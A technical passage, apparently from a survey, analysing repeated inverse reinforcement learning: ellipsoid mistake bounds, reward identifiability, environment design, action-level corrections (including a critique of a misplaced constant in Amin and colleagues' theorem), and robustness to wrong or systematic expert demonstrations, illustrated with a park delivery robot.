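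After two tasks, the park robot's estimate for grass was 1/9, which is 0.31 too high. If a third task deducts 1/9 for time on grass, the robot is indifferent between the grass and the empty paths, although the grass is then worth −0.31 to the person. So the robot can still err, as the proposition implies, but it can't use the proposition to discover this by itself, because only someone who controls the tasks can test whether a mistake is still possible.

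**Control over the task reward alone.** Amin and colleagues also study a learner that must work in one fixed environment but can set the task reward R. This is often more realistic than rebuilding the environment. For example, a company can change what it pays for a delivery more easily than it can move the park's paths.

How much the learner can find out depends on how varied the available policies are. Amin and colleagues measure this with spread(X), where X is a matrix with d rows and K columns, and each column is a policy's vector. The spread is the d-th largest singular value of X after the average column is subtracted from each column. Equivalently, for each direction of length 1 in the space of rewards, we can take its dot product with every centred column and compute the square root of the sum of their squares. The spread is the smallest value this gives for any direction, so it is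 large when the policies differ noticeably in every direction.

Suppose the robot has three routes, with vectors (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). The average is (1/6, 1/6), so the centred columns are (−1/6, −1/6), (1/3, −1/6) and (−1/6, 1/3). Multiplying the centred matrix by its transpose gives

| | Crowds | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| **Crowds** | 1/6 | −1/12 |
| **Grass** | −1/12 | 1/6 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 1/4 and 1/12, and the singular values are their square roots, 0.5 and 0.29. The spread is therefore 0.29. The weakest direction is (1, 1), in which the rewards for crowds and grass rise or fall together.

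According to Theorem 4, some sequence of task rewards, with a length of order d² log(d/ε), brings every entry of the ellipsoid algorithm's centre to within

ε · √((K − 1)/2) / spread(X)

of θ*. For the three routes this is about 3.5ε. If the robot could spend all its time in a crowd or on grass instead of half, the spread would double and the error limit would halve.

The learner again sets R = −c, so all the routes tie. If c is far enough from θ*, at least one route is worse than the best by more than ε, and proposing it leads to a mistake and a cut. The theorem also assumes that the learner breaks each tie in favour of the worst route, but a learner that doesn't know θ* can't tell which route that is. It can instead repeat the task, proposing each of the K routes in turn until the person rejects one. If the person approves all of them, the search ends. With three routes and a tolerance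 of 0.1, the ellipsoid algorithm makes at most 48 mistakes, so the whole procedure takes at most 147 tasks.

In this small example, the final approvals give a better guarantee than the theorem does. They imply that the values of the three routes under θ* − c are all within ε of one another. The first route is worth 0 and each of the other two is worth half of one entry, so neither entry can be wrong by more than 2ε.

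In larger environments, K is the number of policies, which can be so large that the theorem's limit is useless when applied to all of them. But the theorem also holds for any subset of the columns, so the learner can pick a few very different policies. It needs at least d + 1 of them for the spread to be above zero.

If every policy has the same vector, all policies are equally good whatever R is, and the person's behaviour reveals nothing. Partial versions of this problem are more common. Suppose every route in the park takes the robot through equal amounts of crowd and grass, such as (0, 0), (0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5). Only the sum of the two rewards then affects the choice, so rewards of (−0.8, −0.2) and (−0.5, −0.5) lead to the same behaviour under every R, and the spread is zero. The arbitrary baseline is another partial case, because every policy's shares of time add up to 1.

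### Experts who do not always choose the best action

All these results assume that the expert behaves optimally. Most later work on identification instead assumes that the expert maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how random they are. Such an expert picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/λ), where Q is the total discounted value of taking that action and then continuing as usual.

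Because of this noise, how often the expert chooses each option reveals the size of a preference as well as its direction. With λ = 1, an expert choosing once between options worth 1 and 0 takes the better one 73 per cent of the time. If the options are worth 2 and 0, it does so 88 per cent of the time. A perfect expert would take the better option every time in both cases. If the learner knows λ, the noise sets the unit of the reward, much as the task reward does in repeated IRL.

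Even so, one environment is not enough if rewards can depend on the action as well as the state. Cao and colleagues showed that a reward r fits the expert's policy π exactly when

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (average of v over the next states)

for some function v, which is the expert's expected discounted total from each state onwards. Observing the policy places no restriction on v. With n states, n numbers remain free, because the learner can't separate what the expert likes about an action from what it expects to follow. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this result also carries the names of Magnac and Thesmar, who published on the problem in 2002, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from finite to general sets of states and actions.

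A second environment usually resolves the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments with the same reward identify it up to a constant if their transition probabilities or discount factors differ in a suitable way. Rolland and colleagues gave a version of this condition that a computer can check. The formula above must give the same reward in both environments, which produces one linear equation for each state and action. The unknowns are the 2n entries of the two functions v. Since the constant can never be determined, the reward is identifiable up to that constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2n − 1.

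Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. On a grid of 100 squares, it was enough to change either how often the agent slipped to a random neighbouring square or only the discount factor.

A noisy expert may reveal the rewards in a single environment if they depend only on the state, as in repeated IRL. The relative frequencies of two actions in the same state then depend only on what follows each action, so they determine v up to a constant if the actions lead to sufficiently different places. Any connected maze in which the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring square meets this condition. In the maze with squares x and y, a noisy expert would sometimes move onto y and stay there, so the learner would find out about y without changing the maze.

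Two environments, or even one, are enough only if the expert is random in the assumed way and the learner knows λ and the expert's exact action probabilities, including those of actions the expert hardly ever takes. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't follow this idealised model. They extend their results to other forms of regularisation, but leave open whether any of these describes people better. Each demonstration from a perfect expert reveals much less about the reward, but the learner needs no theory of the expert's errors.

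Rolland and colleagues also found that if some part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward. Repeated IRL has the same limitation. The share of time with a north wind is the same for every policy, so no choice reveals how much the person likes a north wind.

An agent can often act well in a new environment without knowing the exact reward. Rolland and colleagues give a weaker condition for this, which is that watching an expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further. They tested this on a windy grid with 400 states, where the wind could push the agent an extra square. When they combined experts from four environments with different winds, any reward that fit all four also gave the optimal policy under other wind patterns, although the reward itself remained unidentified.

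Knowing the relevant features can remove the ambiguity altogether. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, in which productivity varies independently of the firm's decisions. With a separate reward for every state and action, the matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed for identification. But when they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they could identify the three weights exactly from two environments.

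### Choosing environments by what they are worth

Amin and Singh's greedy rule treats all uncertainty about the reward alike, but a learner doesn't need to know the reward of a state that no sensible policy would visit. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by how much value the learner could lose because of its uncertainty. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over rewards. For each environment, it finds the policy with the smallest average loss under that distribution, and it asks for a demonstration in the environment where this loss is largest. If the loss is zero in every available environment, the average reward under the distribution gives optimal behaviour in all of them, and the learner can stop even if it hasn't identified the reward.

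They tested this in a maze with three goal squares, worth 1 each, and several strips of lava, worth −1 per square. The learner could move obstacles, and it saw two trajectories in each maze. It located all three goals and the lava strips after three mazes of its own choosing. A learner that stayed in one maze found only the nearest goal, because the expert never went to the others. A learner given three random mazes also didn't find every goal.

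For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues used an approximate version with neural networks. The learner had 50 trajectories in total, and the researchers tested the inferred reward in environments where it had never seen the expert. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 100.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | Original environment only |
|---|---|---|---|
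| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer (jointed swimming robot) | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Seeing several environments helped in most of these tasks. The benefit of choosing them carefully is less certain, since random choice did slightly better for two of the robots and the margins of error were wide. For the swimming robot, a program that only copied the expert's actions scored 130, well above the score achieved with any of the inferred rewards. The best way to swim evidently changed little when gravity or the robot's body changed, so knowing the reward offered little advantage.

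These experiments did not come with a guarantee on how many demonstrations the learner would need. In November 2026, Villin and colleagues gave such a guarantee for noisy experts and rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Their learner also keeps an ellipsoid of plausible rewards, but as a statistical estimate that tightens with more data rather than a region that shrinks only after mistakes. The ellipsoid is wide in directions where the demonstrations have revealed little. The learner first tries each available environment in turn for a while, then picks the one where the expert's behaviour is most sensitive to changes in the reward along those directions.

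The learner's loss in value, even in the worst of the available environments, then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories. The rate depends on how many unknown weights the environments can reveal, but not on the number of environments. If a new environment depends on a part of the reward that none of the available ones reveal, the bound has a second term, which more demonstrations in the available environments can't reduce.

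The initial tour of the environments seems to be necessary only for the proof. In one test by Villin and colleagues, the learner had 100 demonstrations from a very uneven set of ten environments with 20 states each. The loss in the worst of 1,000 new environments was 0.13 without the tour, 0.14 with it, 0.17 for Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, 0.20 for taking the environments in turn throughout, and 0.24 for staying in one. When the ten environments differed from one another to a similar degree, all the methods that used several of them had a loss of about 0.03.

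In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), a teacher who already knows the reward chooses a set of environments and the feedback to give in each. The teacher may need more than one environment because, by the paper's first theorem, even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous.

Villin and colleagues also tested their learner on 100 random mazes, each with three possible goals. Without the initial tour, it did as well after 20 trajectories as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues had dismissed such mazes as uninformative, which is correct for a perfect expert, because all its actions are equally good and it may do anything. A noisy expert in the same maze wanders evenly in all directions, so the learner can infer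 that all the squares within reach have the same reward.

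## Correcting single actions instead of whole policies

In the basic protocol, the person compares the average value of the learner's policy with the best policy's, and reveals an exact state occupancy after each mistake. But someone watching a robot sees only one trajectory and can demonstrate only one. Amin and colleagues therefore give a second version of their algorithm, in which the person objects to single actions and takes over where the learner went wrong. The number of mistakes is still bounded, but the bound is far higher, and their theorem understates it because of a misplaced constant.

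### Judging an action

Suppose the delivery robot in the park has to choose between two routes and can't switch afterwards. The lane is either clear all the way or crowded all the way, with equal probability, and the robot can't tell which in advance. The main path is crowded for exactly 65 per cent of the discounted time. The true reward for crowds is −0.8, and there is no task reward. The lane is worth −0.4 on average and the main path −0.52, so the lane is better by 0.12.

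However, on half of its trips down the lane, the robot is in a crowd the whole way and receives a reward of −0.8. A person who judged the policy by one of those trips would reject the better route. The reward on a single trajectory depends partly on luck, so it can't show whether the policy was near-optimal.

Amin and colleagues instead assume that the person can judge each action. Let V\*(s) be the best value obtainable from state s, and let Q\*(s, a) be the value of taking action a there and behaving optimally afterwards. The learner makes an error when

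Q\*(s, a) < V\*(s) − ε.

With a tolerance of 0.1, taking the main path is always an error and taking the lane never is. Whether the robot actually meets a crowd doesn't matter, because the test depends on what the robot could expect when it chose.

### Where the demonstration starts

Amin and colleagues reject having the person demonstrate the whole task from the start after an error. The person may never reach the state where the learner erred, making the demonstration irrelevant to the error. They also cite a selection bias, which one reviewer asked them to explain more clearly.

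An example with a gate shows both problems. Suppose the park's gate is open on one trip in ten. When it is open, the best route is worth 0.8, but the robot takes one worth 0.6. When it is shut, the robot and the person both get 0.1. The person sees an error only when the gate is open, so the robot has always earned 0.6 on the trips that prompt a demonstration. A person who starts again from the beginning usually finds the gate shut, and earns 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17 on average. The demonstration looks 0.43 worse than the robot's behaviour because the robot can make this error only when the gate is open. Nine demonstrations out of ten also don't show what to do when the gate is open.

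The person therefore takes over in the very state where the learner erred and acts optimally from there. (This is a demanding assumption, since *Q-OIL* (2026) found that people's interventions on robots were further from optimal than their ordinary demonstrations.)

Starting there also connects the new test with the old one. If s is the state and π is the learner's policy, then

V^π(s) ≤ Q\*(s, π(s)) < V\*(s) − ε.

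The first inequality holds because the learner can at best act optimally after its first action. So if a new task started in s, the learner's policy would lose more than ε, which is a mistake in the original sense. If the person also revealed the exact occupancy of the best policy from s, the ellipsoid algorithm and its mistake bound would apply unchanged.

The mistake bound still applies when s is treated as a starting state, because it holds even if an adversary chooses every task, including where it starts. So s can depend on the learner's own behaviour, even though the starting distribution in reinforcement learning is usually fixed.

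### One cut for many corrections

A single demonstrated trajectory is a noisy estimate of an occupancy, and a cut based on it can remove θ\*. Suppose the robot still has its initial guess of 0 for every reward, so the two routes tie and it takes the main path. The person corrects it by taking the lane, which happens to be crowded. The demonstration's share of time in crowds is 1, compared with 0.65 for the main path. A learner that treated this share as the lane's true occupancy would conclude that the person likes crowds and discard every negative reward for crowds, including the true one.

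Amin and colleagues' Algorithm 2 avoids this by averaging many corrections before it makes a cut:

1. The learner receives a task, finds the best policy for c + R, where c is the centre of its ellipsoid, and follows that policy for one trajectory.
2. If it makes an error in some state s, the person takes over and demonstrates H steps from s.
3. The learner computes the discounted share of time that the demonstration spent in each state, and adds this vector to a running total, Z\*.
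4. It computes the exact occupancy of its own policy from s, which it can do because it knows the environment, and adds this to another total, Z.
5. After n corrections, it keeps the half of the ellipsoid where (θ − c) · (Z\* − Z) ≥ 0, encloses that half in a new ellipsoid, and resets both totals to zero.

A reviewer of Amin and colleagues' paper asked what the totals mean, and suggested that Z divided by n is the occupancy of a single policy started at random from the n states where it erred. This is right if the task stays the same. If the task changes, the learner plans a new policy for each task, and only the centre c stays fixed during the batch. The corrections can still come from different tasks, because R cancels out of each correction separately.

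Because the centre is fixed, the robot will keep taking the main path until the batch is full, however often the person corrects it.

### Why the averaged cut is safe

In the original proof, no cut removes θ\* because (θ\* − c) · (x\* − x) is greater than ε. The same inequality holds for the average of n corrections if the learner has exact occupancies. Sampled trajectories introduce two kinds of error that can reduce this margin, and Amin and colleagues limit each to ε/3.

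The first is truncation, because the person demonstrates only H steps. The missing steps carry a share γ^H of the total weight. No entry of θ\* − c exceeds 2 in absolute value, provided the learner makes the extra cuts that keep the centre inside the original cube. Truncation therefore changes the result by at most 2γ^H. The theorem sets

H = log(12/ε) / (1 − γ), rounded up.

With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, the person has to demonstrate 48 steps each time, and the truncation error is at most 0.013, below the permitted 0.033. (The proof needs only log(6/ε), which gives 41 steps.) With γ = 0.99 and the same tolerance, the person has to demonstrate 479 steps.

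The other error comes from sampling, since the person's trajectories may be luckier or unluckier than average. To limit it, Amin and colleagues use Azuma's inequality. It applies to a running sum in which each new term averages zero, given everything that came before, and never exceeds b in absolute value. The probability that the sum of n terms exceeds

b · √(2n · log(2/p))

in absolute value is less than p. The terms don't have to be independent, which matters here because past corrections influence where the learner errs next.

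If both errors stay within their limits, the averaged margin is still greater than ε − ε/3 − ε/3 = ε/3. The rest of the proof is the same as for the ellipsoid algorithm, except that the box that no cut removes extends only ε/6 from θ\* in each coordinate. The number of cuts is at most

2d(d + 1) · ln(12√d/ε).

For ten unknowns and a tolerance of 0.1, this allows 1,306 cuts, not much more than the 1,065 allowed with exact occupancies, but each cut now requires n corrections. Amin and colleagues state in Theorem 5 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total number of errors is of order d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

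### The misplaced constant

The theorem gives the batch size as

n = log( 4d(d + 1) · log(6√d/ε) / δ ) / (32ε²), rounded up.

The proof requires much more. Both the expected and the sampled shares of time in a demonstration add up to at most 1, so the difference between them has an ℓ1 norm of at most 2. Multiplying this by the largest possible entry of θ\* − c gives b = 4, the figure in the appendix. For the average sampling error to stay within ε/3, n must satisfy

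4 · √(2n · L) ≤ nε/3, or n ≥ 288 · L / ε²,

where L is the logarithm in the theorem with 12 in place of 6. (That is a small discrepancy between the theorem and its proof.) The number 32 equals 2b², so it probably belongs above the line, multiplied by the 9 that comes from squaring ε/3.

This is how the batch sizes compare for a tolerance of 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

| Unknowns (d) | Limit on cuts | Corrections per cut, as printed | Corrections per cut, from the proof | Limit on all corrections, from the proof |
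|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 | 24 | 225,000 | 14 million |
| 10 | 1,306 | 34 | 313,000 | 409 million |
| 100 | 143,000 | 49 | 448,000 | 64 billion |

The printed batch size is too small, not just smaller than this proof can justify. With that batch size, the park robot with two unknowns would make a cut after 24 corrections. If it errs on the main path each time, there is a 7.6 per cent chance that the lane is crowded in 16 or more of the 24 demonstrations, in which case the cut removes the true reward. The proof allows a total failure probability of only 5 per cent for all the cuts together.

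The version in the conference proceedings by Amin and colleagues also has 32ε² in the denominator. When Belogolovsky and colleagues adapted the proof to preferences that vary with context, they put the constant above the line. Their batch size is

n = 512k² / ((1 − γ)²ε²),

times a logarithm, where k is the number of features. They don't normalise values by (1 − γ) or divide them by the number of features, so their b is 4k/(1 − γ). They also allow for experts whose preferences differ slightly, which adds a third source of error, and they limit each source to ε/4. The constant is then 2 × 4² × 4² = 512. The same calculation with ε/3 gives 288.

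The constant factor of about 9,000 doesn't change the order of Amin and colleagues' bound, but it turns a long afternoon of corrections into an impractical number. Someone who corrected the learner once a minute for eight hours every day would need nearly two years to complete one batch of 313,000, and the learner wouldn't change its guess during that time.

### How much of this is unavoidable

These figures are guarantees for the worst case, and some of the excess comes from the method of proof. The sampled term always lies between −2 and 2, so Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the width of that interval, reduces 288 to 72. With ten unknowns, each cut still needs about 78,000 corrections. Acting on the centroid instead of the ellipsoid's centre would reduce the number of cuts from 1,306 to about 104, but each cut would still need a large batch. In the example with the two routes, a few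 hundred corrections would be enough for a safe cut, because the demonstrations vary less than the proof allows for.

The algorithm also ignores useful information by recording which states the person visited but not which actions they chose. One demonstration would show the robot that the person takes the lane, and since the robot knows the transition probabilities, it could calculate the lane's exact occupancy without any sampling. This is harder in a larger environment, because a single trajectory shows the person's choices in only a few states.

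The limit's dependence on the tolerance is a more basic problem. Making the tolerance ten times stricter raises the limit for ten unknowns by less than half when occupancies are exact, but more than a hundredfold when the expert provides trajectories. Belogolovsky and colleagues conclude that the ellipsoid method loses its theoretical advantage once the expert provides only samples. The methods they compare it with, which adjust the reward in small steps, also need on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations, but they can use one noisy trajectory per step instead of a batch. These methods' guarantees concern average loss, not the number of mistakes, so the comparison is rough.

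Belogolovsky and colleagues tested the ellipsoid algorithm only with exact feature expectations, and did not test its batch version. In their driving simulation, the other methods did about as well with sampled trajectories of 40 steps as with exact information.

Later methods use corrections without needing to estimate the expert's occupancy. In *RLIF* (2023), the learner gets a reward for every step on which the expert does not intervene, and it uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find behaviour that avoids interventions. The paper bounds how far the resulting policy falls short under the true reward. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) studies experts who give the right action for individual states. It proves that such advice can do better than copying demonstrations if the expert's effort is counted per state, but that no general improvement is possible if it is counted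 per trajectory. Neither method estimates θ\*, so the learner can't add a new task reward to what it has learned and plan again.

### Errors in rarely visited states

The first reviewer of Amin and colleagues' paper, which appeared at the NIPS conference, asked whether judging actions is stricter than judging policies. An error might have little effect on the policy's value if it occurs in a state where tasks seldom or never start and which the learner takes a long time to reach.

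The reviewer's suspicion was correct. Suppose the robot starts in one corner of the park on one trip in a hundred, loses 0.5 through its first action there, and otherwise acts perfectly. The error lowers the policy's value by only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, a twentieth of the tolerance, so a person judging the whole policy would approve it, while a person judging single actions would correct the robot whenever it erred in that corner. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the error would also have a weight of about 0.01 if the robot reached the corner on every trip but only after 44 steps.

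The general rule is the performance difference lemma, which *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) attributes to Kakade and Langford. A policy's loss is the sum, over all states, of the loss from its action in each state times the expected discounted number of visits to that state. These visits sum to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 in this example, whereas the shares in a state occupancy sum to 1. If 0.01 were the corner's share of discounted time, the policy would lose 0.05 instead of 0.005. Amin and colleagues omit the factor of 1/(1 − γ) when they write that averaging the action losses over the occupancy gives the policy's loss.

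*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* handles rare states by treating the corner as the start of a new task. The robot is certain to lose 0.5 in that task, so its policy is clearly a mistake. The bound covers such tasks too, but under this stricter test an error can count even when the policy was good enough for the original task.

There are good reasons to count such errors. The person intervenes only when the robot is in the corner, so a rare error leads to few corrections, and the robot does lose value on those trips. Judging policies by their average value would let the robot lose 0.5 on as many as one trip in five, indefinitely. But someone who cares only about the average may spend time correcting errors that hardly affect it.

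Judging actions can also be too lenient. Suppose that at every step the robot can walk either on an empty path or in the crowd beside it, again with no task reward. One step in the crowd, followed by perfect behaviour, loses (1 − 0.9) × 0.8 = 0.08. This is within the tolerance of 0.1, so the person doesn't object. The same is true of every later step, so a robot that stays in the crowd forever loses 0.8 and never receives a correction.

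Losses just under the tolerance ε can add up to ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the person would have to object to any action that loses more than 0.01 to guarantee that the whole policy loses no more than 0.1. For ten unknowns, this stricter tolerance raises the limit on corrections from 409 million to 58 billion.

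## What the method asks of the expert

The mistake bounds hold for any sequence of tasks, but they depend on how the expert behaves. Amin and colleagues assume that the expert checks the learner's proposal in every task, notices every loss above ε, demonstrates an optimal policy after each mistake, and keeps the same θ* throughout. If the expert misses a mistake, the learner is not corrected on that task, but a single bad demonstration can leave it permanently wrong.

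### Checking every task

With ten unknowns and a tolerance ε of 0.1, a learner that acts on the centroid needs at most 80 demonstrations in a million tasks, but the expert still has to look at all million proposals. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable because the expert only has to say whether the loss is above ε, not how large it is. But to answer, the expert needs some idea of how much better the best policy would be. Belogolovsky and colleagues point out that in practice an expert may be unable to judge a policy's value, which is one reason to have the expert judge single actions instead.

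The checking may never end, because when nature chooses the tasks, the learner may never identify θ*.

Spot checks reduce the person's work but let more mistakes through. Suppose the person checks a random tenth of the proposals. The learner changes its guess only when the person catches a mistake, so the person still catches at most 80. On average they catch one mistake in ten, so the expected total is at most 800. In a million tasks, the person makes about 100,000 checks instead of a million. The limit of 800 holds only if whoever sets the tasks can't predict which ones the person will check.

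### Harm that comes to light later

The person will also miss some losses in the proposals they do check. Amin and colleagues reply that if the person fails to realise that a policy is suboptimal, "arguably it should not be treated as a mistake".

If the expert misses a loss above ε because it is too small to matter to them, their real tolerance is higher than ε. An undeserved approval also can't make the ellipsoid algorithm rule out θ*, because the algorithm ignores approvals. A learner that treated approval as proof of a loss below ε could rule out θ* by mistake.

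The reply is much less convincing when the harm takes time to show. Suppose the delivery robot crosses the same lawn every day. Each crossing causes a loss of 0.2 according to the person's own preferences, but the grass looks healthy until spring. The person approves a hundred crossings and then finds a bare strip of earth. On Amin and colleagues' view, the robot has arguably made no mistakes, but by their formula for the loss it has made a hundred, because the formula uses θ* rather than the person's impression at the time.

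The person can still correct the robot in spring if it has kept a record of its tasks. The robot plans the old task again with its current guess, and if it would still make the mistake, it uses the demonstration for a cut as usual. Suppose the person discovers each mistake D tasks after it happens. All the mistakes the learner makes with one guess then fall within D + 1 consecutive tasks, because the first correction changes the guess. With ten unknowns, the learner makes at most 80 × (D + 1) mistakes, or 8,080 if the delay is a hundred tasks.

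The expert has to trace the harm back to the task that caused it. If a lawn the robot crosses dies after a dry summer, and dogs and cyclists cross it too, the expert may never blame the robot, and then nothing limits how many times it crosses.

### One wrong demonstration

If the expert objects to a policy that loses less than ε but demonstrates a better one, the needless objection does little harm. The cut keeps θ*, though it may remove part of the box around θ* on which the mistake bound depends, so the learner may need more corrections than the bound allows. A suboptimal demonstration is also fine as long as it beats the learner's policy by more than ε. The main danger is a demonstration that is worse than the learner's policy.

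Suppose the park robot has just started, and can either spend half its time in a crowd or stay on the empty paths. Its initial guess is 0 for every reward, so the two options tie. It correctly chooses the empty paths, since the true reward for crowds is −0.8. The person misreads the map, objects, and demonstrates the crowded route. The robot discards every reward under which crowds are bad. Its new ellipse is centred on 0.47 for crowds and extends from −0.47 to 1.41, so it no longer contains the true value.

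From then on, every task has a task reward of 0.6 for time in the crowd, and the robot can spend all its time there or none. The person would stay out, because 0.6 − 0.8 is negative. The robot goes in and receives a correct demonstration, and its estimate for crowds falls to 0.16. After further mistakes, the estimate falls to −0.05 and then −0.19. But it never falls below −0.47, the edge left by the wrong cut, and the robot would stay out only if the estimate were below −0.6. So the robot makes the same mistake in every task, however many correct demonstrations it sees.

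Corrections about grass would stretch the ellipse in the direction of the crowd reward, so the ellipse might, by luck, include the true value again. This can't happen with a learner that stores the exact region.

The mistake bound does provide an alarm. If every demonstration is correct, the ellipsoid algorithm needs at most 48 corrections with two unknowns and a tolerance of 0.1. A 49th correction therefore proves that something has gone wrong, and the learner can discard everything and start again. Let M be the usual limit. Each restart follows M + 1 corrections, at least one of which was faulty, so C faulty corrections lead to at most

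C(M + 1) + M

corrections in total. For the centroid learner with ten unknowns and three faulty corrections, that is 3 × 81 + 80 = 323. The learner doesn't have to know C in advance. But it may act on a false belief for a long time before the alarm goes off, and it then throws away the good demonstrations with the bad.

### Keeping candidates that one answer contradicts

Researchers have studied wrong answers most closely in contextual search, where the learner's only feedback is whether its guess was too high or too low. The problem resembles a game the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam proposed in the 1970s, in which a player must find a number by asking questions and the opponent may lie a limited number of times.

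*Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents* (Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a platform that prices holiday apartments. Most customers value an apartment according to the same fixed weights on its features, but a few behave arbitrarily. Algorithms that repeatedly cut a region of possible weights are brittle here, because one wrong answer can exclude the true weights. The paper's method therefore keeps every candidate set of weights that is contradicted by at most a set number of answers. It may be that no single answer then provides a safe cut, but after enough answers, on the order of d² times the permitted number of contradictions, there is always a cut that makes progress without excluding any of these candidates. With C irrational customers, the total loss is at most on the order of C · d³, times a power of the logarithm of the number of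 rounds.

Paes Leme, Podimata and Schneider (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Contextual Search through Density Updates*, get a better result by never removing a candidate. Their learner gives each candidate a weight and chooses its guess so that the candidates that put the value more than ε/2 above the guess have the same total weight as those that put it more than ε/2 below. After the answer, it multiplies the weights on the side consistent with the answer by 3/2, halves those on the other side, and leaves those in between unchanged.

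This works because of how each answer changes the total weight of the candidates within ε/2 of the truth. A correct answer raises that weight by half if the guess missed by ε or more, and never lowers it if the guess was better. A wrong answer at worst halves it. Since the weight of all candidates stays at 1, the number of bad guesses is at most of the order of C + d log(1/ε). Each wrong answer therefore adds a constant number of mistakes, whereas the restarting learner has to allow for a whole new set of mistakes. The drawback is that computation grows like the number of rounds to the power d.

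The same idea carries over to repeated IRL if the learner chooses by a vote among candidate rewards, as in Dewasurendra's method. After a mistake, some candidates accept only the demonstrated policy, and the learner multiplies their weight by 3/2. It halves the weight of those that accept only its own policy. The second group had at least as much weight as the first, or the learner would have chosen the other policy, so the total never grows. Some candidate close to θ* gains half its weight at every mistake with a correct demonstration, and loses at most half after a wrong one. With (4/ε)ᵈ candidates, the number of mistakes with correct demonstrations is therefore at most

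[ d · ln(4/ε) + C · ln 2 ] / ln 1.5.

For ten unknowns and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is about 91, plus 1.7 for every wrong demonstration. The original vote has a lower limit of 53 but doesn't protect against wrong demonstrations. Both versions are equally impractical to compute.

Some tasks have a structure that exposes errors much sooner. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* covers choices such as picking a fixed number of items from a list. If the expert takes one item and leaves another that could have replaced it, the first must be worth more, and the learner draws an arrow between them. Correct choices cannot produce a cycle, where X is worth more than Y, Y more than Z, and Z more than X. If a cycle appears, at least one choice was wrong, and the learner restarts. Total regret is then at most on the order of (C + 1) · d log d, and again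 the learner does not need to know C. Policies in a decision process generally lack this structure.

All these methods need most of the expert's answers to be right. Sakaue and colleagues give the extreme case of an agent who takes the same null action in every round, which reveals nothing about the agent's objective. When the expert may be suboptimal, they therefore compare the learner's choices with those the expert actually made. The learner's choices are nearly optimal if the expert's are, but otherwise the learner is only guaranteed to do about as well as a poor expert.

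### Preferences that vary or change

Belogolovsky and colleagues relax the assumption of a constant θ* in their Theorem 3.4. In each task, the expert both judges the learner and demonstrates according to a matrix of preferences that may differ slightly from the true one. The difference in any entry can be at most

(1 − γ)ε / (8k),

where k is the number of features. This allows the learner to take corrections from several people with similar preferences, or from one person whose judgement varies a little from day to day. The theorem applies to the batch method, and it limits the number of suboptimal actions with high probability.

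The permitted variation is very small. On Amin and colleagues' scale, where values are normalised, the same argument allows each entry of θ* to vary by up to ε/8 in either direction. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the person's reward for crowds could be anywhere from −0.8125 to −0.7875.

When the person reveals exact occupancies, there is more room. If each entry can vary by δ, a mistake implies that

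(θ* − c) · (x* − x) > ε − 2δ,

because the entries of x* − x have absolute values that sum to at most 2. With δ = ε/4, half of the margin remains, and the ellipsoid algorithm's limit rises by only about 8 mistakes for two unknowns. The crowd reward could then vary between −0.825 and −0.775. At δ = ε/2 the guarantee disappears.

In both cases, the person's preferences vary around a fixed point. People also change their minds. After an accident, someone's reward for crowds might drop from −0.3 to −0.8. By then the learner may have ruled out everything below −0.5, including the new value. Restarting after too many corrections helps here too, because a change in θ* can trigger a restart just as a wrong demonstration can. But if θ* changes often, the learner may spend most of its time relearning it.

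### Errors with a pattern

The results on wrong answers suit an expert who makes occasional mistakes. But many human errors are systematic, so the learner can't treat them as rare exceptions.

A consistent error can look exactly like a preference. A person who always takes the crowded route out of habit, and approves when the robot does the same, behaves like someone who enjoys crowds. The robot will learn a reward that favors crowds, and the mistake bound will hold with respect to that reward. The person will rarely object, although they might have been happier taking a route across the grass.

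Other errors fit no reward function. Suppose the learner plans with γ = 0.9, but the person is more impatient and chooses as if γ were 0.7. Café A is worth 0.5 to them and café B is worth 1. When A is one step away and B is four, the person goes to A, because the three extra steps reduce B's value to 0.7³ ≈ 0.34. The learner discounts B by only 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, so it infers that A must be worth at least 0.73 times as much as B, which rules out the true ratio of 0.5.

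In another task, both cafés are one step away, and there is a task reward of 0.3 for going to A. The person goes to B, because 1 is more than 0.8. This implies that B is worth at least 0.3 more than A. The two conclusions together require B to be worth at least 0.3/0.271, or 1.11, which is above the maximum of 1. So whatever the learner believes, it gets one of the tasks wrong. If the tasks alternate, it makes at least one mistake in every two, forever. (By the person's own reckoning, the losses are 0.16 and 0.2, so with a tolerance of 0.1 they both count.)

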